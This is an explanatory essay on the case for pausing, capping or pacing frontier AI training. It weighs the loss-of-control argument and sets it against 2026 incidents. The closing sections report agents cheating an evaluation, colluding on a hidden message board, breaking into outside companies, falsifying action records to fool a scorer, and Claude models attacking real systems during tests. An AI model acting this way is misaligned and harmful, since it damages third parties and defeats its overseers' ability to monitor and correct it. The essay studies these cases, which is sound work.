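# The case for limiting large-scale AI training: catastrophic risk and economic harm

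## What would be limited, and what a case for it must show

A training run is the computation in which a developer builds an AI model from data, before anyone uses it. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and only a handful of companies can pay for them. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, politicians, campaigners and company heads have argued that these runs should stop, shrink or slow down. Some fear a catastrophe in which increasingly capable systems escape human control or help someone kill large numbers of people. Others object to AI's effects on workers, the distribution of wealth and other things to which people have a moral claim. Many share both concerns, but the two do not always support the same limit.

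### Training, compute and scaling

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding tools, consists of billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) and a fixed procedure for predicting what comes next in a text. The parameters start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, developers reward the model for helpful answers and for solving problems. Then they freeze the parameters and release the model. Answering users' questions also takes computation, but a limit on training would not restrict this because it happens after training.

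Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A rule of thumb for the first stage is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

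Legislators who want to single out the most powerful models set thresholds for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability so far) sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both laws attach duties to crossing the threshold but don't forbid it. Compute suits the purpose because a developer knows the figure, at least roughly, before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Large training runs also need chips from very few suppliers and large, power-intensive buildings that inspectors can find.

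The other reason is that capability has risen with compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's prediction error changes as training grows. The error fell smoothly, as a power of compute with an exponent of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11 per cent. These modest gains in predicting text brought large gains in what models could do with text, and developers have since focused on scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with more compute and data. The formula covers only prediction error, and no similarly precise law predicts how much compute will produce a particular ability, such as writing malware, so the link between more compute and more danger rests on experience.

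Compute is only one of the inputs that improve a model. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists four major factors, the first of which is the quantity and quality of data. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, so the models that fall under a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year.

In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents. They plan a job, write and run code and check the results for hours at a time, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that length was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that, and it was doubling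 roughly every four months. In May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its software, though people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

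### Pauses and compute caps

A pause halts the training of models beyond a stated level, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. The best-known demand for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published in March 2023. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Its reasons included both economic harm and catastrophic risk: "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

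A week later, the Future of Life Institute narrowed its demand in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explaining that the pause would not stop all AI research or affect products already on the market. The FAQs also set the threshold at models "larger" than GPT-4, whereas the letter says "more powerful". Any law would have had to choose between the two, because a small model with better training can outperform a large one, and an inspector can check only size in advance. The choice never arose because the letter "was not heeded", as the institute conceded in its *Statement* (2026).

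A compute cap is a ban on training runs above a stated number of operations, and it need not have an end date. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed one in a draft treaty of November 2025. Their limit is 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and the 100-billion-parameter model in the calculation above would exceed it. A looser version limits how fast training compute grows rather than the size of a run. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute". The signatories of the pause letter quoted that sentence and replied that the point had arrived.

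Limits can also target data centres. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws protecting the public from AI. Those laws would be largely economic. They would have to prevent job displacement, spread the wealth of AI companies and keep utility bills from rising, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, an article on the website of the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill would limit training only loosely, since companies could go on training in the data centres they have.

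### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some campaigners focus less on the size of a training run than on the system it produces. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Hardin (2026), writing on the institute's behalf in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The statement now has more than 134,000 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, from opposite ends of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

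The statement's signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasts it with the temporary pause of 2023. Russell is right that the prohibition could be lifted under certain conditions. But the statement sets no date for meeting them and doesn't specify who would decide whether they have been met, so in practice it would work as a ban for as long as experts disagree about that.

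Sanders has since called for a ban as well as a pause. On 3 September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has safety rules in force. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) bases the demand on control alone, arguing that company leaders admit they are losing control of the technology and that letting them make it more advanced is therefore irresponsible. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that the companies once promised something similar. In 2023, for example, Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying releases if its models outpaced its safeguards. In a later Senate speech, reported in Giella's (2026) *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency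 Over AI, Demands Ban*, Sanders cited jobs, privacy and children's well-being alongside the threat to human existence.

The bill's reach depends on its definitions, which are broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) counts as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model as good as a competent professional in many fields would meet that definition but fall well short of the one in the 2025 statement. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it is hard to say how much frontier development it would stop until a regulator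 interprets these terms. Because nobody can predict a model's capabilities from the plan for its training run, the regulator would have to test models during training or use a proxy such as compute. The vagueness matters more because breaking the law could mean up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The idea gained support inside the AI companies during 2026, and press reports have often conflated it with a pause. The clearest example is Anthropic's June post on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI doing the research that produces more capable AI and so speeding up its own progress. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic "took the time to advocate for a pause on AI development", though only if well-resourced rivals in several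 countries stopped too. SiliconANGLE (2026) presented a global agreement to pause or slow down as the company's solution.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make a more guarded claim in the post. They write that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or ..." frontier development, and that Anthropic will work on ways for companies to verify that the others have stopped. If such ways existed, Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause whenever other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark think an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing, but that a company pausing alone would mostly change who is in the lead.

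More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request in July, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Sanders nonetheless cited their warning about losing control in his argument for an immediate pause. It was fair to cite the warning, but not to suggest that the signatories shared his remedy.

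By September some company leaders wanted AI development to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. The same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, because safety researchers could now use the extra time well. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed having outside evaluators work inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

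In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He instead wants legislators to adopt mandatory risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and general pacing of the frontier.

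Under the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, and that Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, 14 days is about a ninth of the doubling time, and 60 to 90 days is half to three quarters of it. These fractions overstate the effect of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. A wait before use restricts a finished model rather than its training, so a legislator could adopt it without a compute threshold.

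People who want a real stop are unimpressed by Amodei's plan. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalls comparing the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Having seen the 14 days, he thinks 85 would have been fairer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal during the pause. He would resume, slowly, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about how much time is needed. Amodei wrote in September that a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the danger, but Lifland thinks that making it very small will take many years, which is longer than the American lead over China.

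### Four questions for any training limit

All these proposals ask governments or companies to give something up in order to avoid a harm. Whether the limit is a pause, a cap, a prohibition or a slower pace, and whether the harm is extinction or unemployment, anyone arguing for it has to answer the same four questions:

1. How grave is the harm, and how likely?
2. Do larger training runs cause it?
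3. Would a limit reduce it, and do so better than other measures?
4. What would the limit cost?

Public arguments tend to focus on how severe the harm would be and say little about the rest of the case. Sanders's September essay, for example, gives reasons to think that companies are losing control of their systems, but it assumes that more advanced systems would be harder to control, which is plausible but needs an argument. He recognizes that other countries affect whether a pause would help, and calls for them to work together, but doesn't say what happens if they refuse. Favaro and Clark address that problem, warning that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Sanders also doesn't discuss the benefits a pause might delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, weighs every year of delay against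 the cures that AI might bring.

A little notation shows how the answers fit together. Let H be the size of the harm, p₀ its probability without the limit, p₁ its probability with the limit, and K the limit's cost. On a plain weighing of consequences the limit is worth having only if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > K

and if no other measure does better for its price. Evidence about gravity and likelihood fixes H and p₀. Evidence about causes and about enforcement fixes the gap between p₀ and p₁, and a very large H can justify a limit even when that gap is small. Someone who objects that AI training violates people's rights may refuse to put the wrong into a sum at all, but still has to show that the limit would prevent it.

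Suppose a company dismisses 400 of its 500 call-centre workers and gives their work to a model already on sale. The model took a larger training run than its predecessor, which could not do the job. The harm is serious and certain, and scaling helped to cause it. If Congress then pauses all training beyond today's level, the company keeps its model and the 400 stay out of work. For them p₀ and p₁ are both 1, so the difference is zero and their losses cannot justify the pause, however large H is. Favaro and Clark expect similar losses on a larger scale, with firms of 100 people doing the work of 1,000 even if capabilities were frozen at their June level. Retraining or wage insurance could help the 400, but the pause could protect only workers whose jobs are still beyond today's models.

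## Testing the argument that scaling leads to loss of control

The catastrophic case for a training limit rests largely on one argument, which is older than today's language models. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI with a goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012, and Stuart Russell brought it to a wide readership in 2019. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the starkest version of the conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has five premises:

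1. Continued scaling will produce systems that outperform people at most tasks.
2. Training rewards behaviour and does not install chosen goals, so developers cannot be sure what a model will pursue.
3. For most goals, it helps to keep running, gain resources and avoid correction.
4. Recursive self-improvement may shorten the time available to notice and repair errors.
5. Once a system is capable enough, a failure cannot be undone.

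Together they suggest that further scaling risks a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

Other writers divide the argument differently. *Loss of control*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, starts with the claim that people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and criticises a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith adds that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that misaligned ones (those with goals their developers did not intend) may still look good enough to release. His version has no step about self-improvement, so the argument can be made without it. The conclusion depends on most of the other steps being true together, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who is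 80 per cent sure of each of five steps, given the ones before it, should be only about a third sure of the conclusion.

### More capability, without chosen goals

The premise about scaling is an extrapolation. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what models can do. If that increase continues, he expects AI to surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. This "powerful AI", as he calls it, would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

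Amodei concedes that the trend may not last. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives some reasons why it might not. AI researchers cluster around popular ideas, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. Each time a model masters a benchmark, its makers discover that the benchmark measured less than they had hoped. But Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They dispute the predicted consequences. Task length has also grown rapidly since they wrote, which supports the extrapolation.

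The premise about goals comes from how training works. A developer rewards outputs, and training strengthens whatever internal process produced them, but several different processes can earn the same reward. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, because the rewards had never clearly separated collecting keys from opening chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A developer can also reward the wrong thing by mistake. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it blocked its view by putting a bucket over its head.

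Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced humans who like sweet food and invent calorie-free sweeteners. Amodei is far less pessimistic but shares the premise, and describes training as closer to "growing" something than "building" it.

Thorstad objects that the best-known failures involve very simple systems, while a language model is trained on text about nearly every subject and understands what people mean. Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would give people tumours to test drugs, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He adds that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is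 misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or values something else enough to outweigh that harm.

The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence, because training rewards chatbots for giving good answers to moral questions. We can infer little from it about what a much more capable model would do halfway through a month-long task with nobody checking its answers. More testing may not settle the matter either, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thorstad's point about degrees is stronger. Developers have reason to be unsure of a model's goals because of how training works, but this gives them no reason to assume that those goals are monstrous.

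### Whether most goals lead to power

The premise about power is supposed to close that gap. Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference, for example, would help with both curing cancer and making paperclips. Staying switched on is another such aim. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off.

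Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve most goals, which is hard to deny. The second, stronger claim is that many agents would therefore seek power. The loss-of-control argument depends on the third and strongest claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

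In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the premise on a mathematical footing. Their model has an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. The power of a state *s* is roughly the average, over all the reward functions the agent might have, of how well it could do from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, V\* is the highest total reward the agent can collect from that state, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers all the options of another and more, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the state with more options as favour the other. This result is relevant to shutdown, which leaves an agent only one option.

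To illustrate the reasoning, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three other states, and the four final states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown gets the top reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, an agent that maximises reward stays on. If there are 99 other states instead of three, it stays on in 99 per cent of the orders.

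Thorstad answers by replacing the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 300 states and there are three outside it, the same counting argument implies that the agent will go to Dreamland 99 per cent of the time. Engineers could then solve the shutdown problem by offering every agent a Dreamland. That seems too easy, probably because a sophisticated agent would treat 300 ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. But if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Developers also don't choose a model's goals at random.

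Defenders of the premise reply that it never rested mainly on the mathematics. They argue that a system that reliably achieves difficult aims has to be good at getting what it needs and at not being stopped, and that a developer who trained those habits away would have a less useful product than a competitor who kept them. This is plausible for businesses and armies but less obvious for a coding agent, which might in theory finish more programs by taking over the world but has only been trained to think about code. Thorstad shows that the strong claim about power lacks a proof, but does not show that it is false.

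### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei disagrees with people who treat loss of control as inevitable. As he describes it, their reasoning is that a model practises on a huge variety of tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and so the model learns to seek power everywhere, including in the real world. He thinks this "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof and treats one possible outcome as the expected one. He says people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often such clean stories turn out to be wrong.

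Amodei's main example is the assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. He reports that Anthropic's researchers instead find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these personas. Later training can also teach a model both what to achieve and how to go about it.

Amodei does accept a more moderate argument. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and they become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, so some of those behaviours may be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals, or decide that it is in a video game where the goal is to kill all the other players. None of these depends on power being useful for most goals, and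 Amodei thinks people can see the danger without knowing which one will happen.

Several critics accused him of attacking a caricature of the argument. Yudkowsky has long maintained that the single goal is only a teaching device, and that a superintelligence with a hundred different goals would take everyone's resources just as surely. This answers the objection about a single goal, but only if the system gives human welfare too little weight, and whether it would is still in dispute.

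Other critics say that Amodei relies on models that people can still supervise, and that we can learn little from these about systems whose actions no human could follow. This is the better reply, especially because Amodei thinks AI may be only a year or two away from building its own successors. Any decent persona in today's models would then have to survive several generations of AI-built models. But if today's models are a poor guide to future ones, people who expect catastrophe by default can't rely on them either. Neither side has shown what the usual outcome would be.

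### Recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". A model helps write the code, design the experiments and improve the training methods for its successor. The successor does the same work better, so the next generation arrives sooner.

Suppose each doubling of capability requires k times as much research as the one before, and the improved system can do research e times as fast. If one doubling takes time T, the next takes T × k/e, so the process accelerates if e is greater than k.

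Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each improved system does twice as much research, so that e = 2. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, ten doublings take a little under four years, and the tenth takes less than a month. If each needs three times as much, ten doublings take about 113 years. In the fast case, a safety team that needs three months to investigate a fault can finish during any of the first five doublings, but from the sixth onwards a more capable system arrives before the team understands the old one.

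The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names this as its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in 2025 that the loop would begin within two to ten years. Amodei believes it has already started.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI development has relied on AI for years, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that progress without sudden jumps can still be dangerously fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also object that many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better design cannot remove them.

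Much of their evidence concerns slow adopters such as hospitals, but an AI company can use its own model for research without waiting for them. It still needs chips to run experiments, and a more capable model does not speed up their delivery. In the formula, a shortage of chips lowers e, possibly by enough to stop the acceleration. The premise still holds, because the premise is only that self-improvement *may* shorten the time for repairs.

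### Whether people could recover from a failure

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will not work for a system able to prevent the fix, so developers would have to succeed on the first attempt. Amodei sees a particular danger when systems become more powerful than people, because they can suddenly do more things, including hiding their actions.

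Narayanan and Kapoor make their main objection here. They divide the route to disaster into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. Most alignment research assumes that very capable systems will become powerful and tries to make them well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop them from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They argue that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable on lesser ones. A robot that broke traffic laws on its way to buy paperclips would be withdrawn long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Auditors, real-time monitors, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on access can contain a system even if nobody fully knows its goals. In the *guide* they say such control does not even seem "particularly hard".

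They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurement settled the question. The comparison offers limited reassurance because measuring an asteroid's path doesn't bring it any closer, while the most informative experiment on a more capable model is to build one, which might create the danger being studied.

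The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, will determine how fast people adopt AI. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without going through their hospitals. It also notes that a chatbot that had called itself "MechaHitler" was soon back online, with millions of people relying on its answers. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and only weak evidence about the technology they are adopting.

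The argument from earned trust also has a gap, because a system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass every earlier trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and reasonably note that defenders can inspect a model's internals and use AI to help them. Some people hope that well-behaved AI systems would restrain a bad one. Amodei doubts this because companies use similar training methods, so their models could fail in the same way at the same time.

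This objection about power is the most serious challenge to the loss-of-control argument, because it would still apply if AI became extremely capable. Its weak point is the assumption that companies will keep expensive controls when a competitor has dropped them. The controls would also do little if people voluntarily gave up their influence through a series of economic decisions.

### What a pause needs and what a ban needs

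A pause until developers can check their models requires much less of this argument than a ban with no foreseeable end.

| Claim | Pause until checks improve | Indefinite ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling leads to systems that outperform people | It could happen within the next few generations | It will happen whenever scaling resumes |
| Developers cannot be sure of a model's goals | True now | Likely to remain true |
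| Most goals lead to power-seeking | Not needed if some models could be dangerous for any reason | Needed, unless something else keeps the danger high |
| Self-improvement shortens the time for repairs | Needed only to justify stopping before clear warning signs | Not needed |
| A failure cannot be undone | Needed | Needed |

*What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, another LessWrong post, calls the extreme view of power-seeking "a key pillar" of the argument for slowing or stopping AI. It rejects that view and holds that a trained professional can use AI safely. If that is right, it greatly weakens the case for an indefinite ban, which depends on the danger staying high enough to justify giving up the benefits permanently. It weakens the case for a pause less, because someone who thinks power-seeking is unlikely can still want time to check for it, and for the stranger failures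 on Amodei's list, before an error becomes irreversible.

Amodei accepts nearly everything in the middle column. His objections to a pause concern whether it would work, given authoritarian rivals, and what benefits would be lost. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also belongs mostly in the middle column, because its prohibition is conditional. If nobody ever found a way to establish safety, its supporters would need the claims in the right column.

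### Why the limit falls on training

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments should mainly regulate its use. That makes sense for a call centre or a hospital. But the loss-of-control argument concerns a system that could do damage before it has any customers, and a rule about what hospitals may do with a model would not cover that. Developers give new models tools and let them write and run code inside the company, and the AI Futures Project expects developers to be the first to adopt each advance.

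A finished model is also a file, which a thief can copy and run for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Its developer already owns enough chips to run millions of copies. Once training is finished, a government can no longer decide whether the system will exist. It has to control everyone who has a copy and, if the argument is right, the system itself.

Limiting training is a blunt way to do this, because it would block harmless models along with dangerous ones and still let companies keep using existing models for AI research. If self-improvement is the main worry, a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, which restricts what a new model may be used for inside the company, addresses the danger more directly than a cap on the size of a training run. But it is much harder to enforce, because an inspector can count chips but cannot easily see what thousands of researchers are asking a model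 to do.

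## Checking that argument against what AI systems have done

Three of the argument's five premises can be partly checked now. The other two concern systems that outperform people at most tasks, which do not exist yet, and failures that cannot be undone, which would be too dangerous to test. If developers cannot choose a model's goals, some models should behave in ways their developers tried to prevent. If gaining access and avoiding correction help with most goals, models should sometimes do both during ordinary tasks. If AI is speeding up AI research, there should be signs of it in company records. Evidence on all three premises arrived in 2026, much of it from unplanned incidents.

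### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data using only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. Within days, hundreds of them were breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

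Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

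The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass. Within hours they could produce the hidden data for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them, and they hoped that files at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so any of these agents could have passed by handing in the answer it already had.

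The evidence for this motive comes mainly from the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

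This is strong evidence that training can produce conduct a developer did not choose, since the instructions clearly ruled out other routes to the answer. It doesn't explain how the conduct arose. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the models had learned to cooperate because some of their training rewarded it, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue this. They also could not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

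The premise that most goals lead to power gets more mixed support. Agents that started with the modest aim of passing a test went on to acquire administrator rights and outside computers, and at least a fifth of those in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. The agents were also surprisingly willing to be shut down. Coordinators on the board recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances, and told one to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath", which it did. Russell's coffee-fetching robot resists the off switch because it has a job to finish, but these agents gave up their own jobs to help others finish theirs. This is somewhat reassuring about self-preservation, but it counts against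 the hope that AI systems will restrain one another.

OpenAI also had a warning. In late June its agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store and left messages for one another there. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, the company paused some tests, replaced the store and wiped the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were communicating again. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that such systems are not especially hard to contain, but their argument also depends on companies containing them, and OpenAI restarted the tests before it had blocked this kind of communication.

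People recovered from the failure. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an external process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A related compromise of OpenAI's own systems lasted longer. These events don't support the premise that a failure cannot be undone, but that premise is about much more capable systems.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors and expect that others remain. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the investigators could check them against two sets of records, but their account of what the agents were thinking is less reliable.

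### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's cases involved single agents and a different mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic then found a fourth case, from January, and published a longer assessment in September. In each test, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

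Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. An unreleased research model did the same, but stopped once it identified the systems as real. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing malicious software in a public library. After 15 systems installed it, the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

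In July Anthropic had described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what it wrote. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the record, varying the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

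Anthropic calls the first fault biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The second is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. The other models had milder versions of these faults. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it.

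These cases also support the premise about goals, though there are fewer of them and the developer was assessing its own product. METR has an agreement to investigate them independently. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, but we cannot calculate a rate from that because we don't know how many of the recorded runs gave a model a chance to do similar harm.

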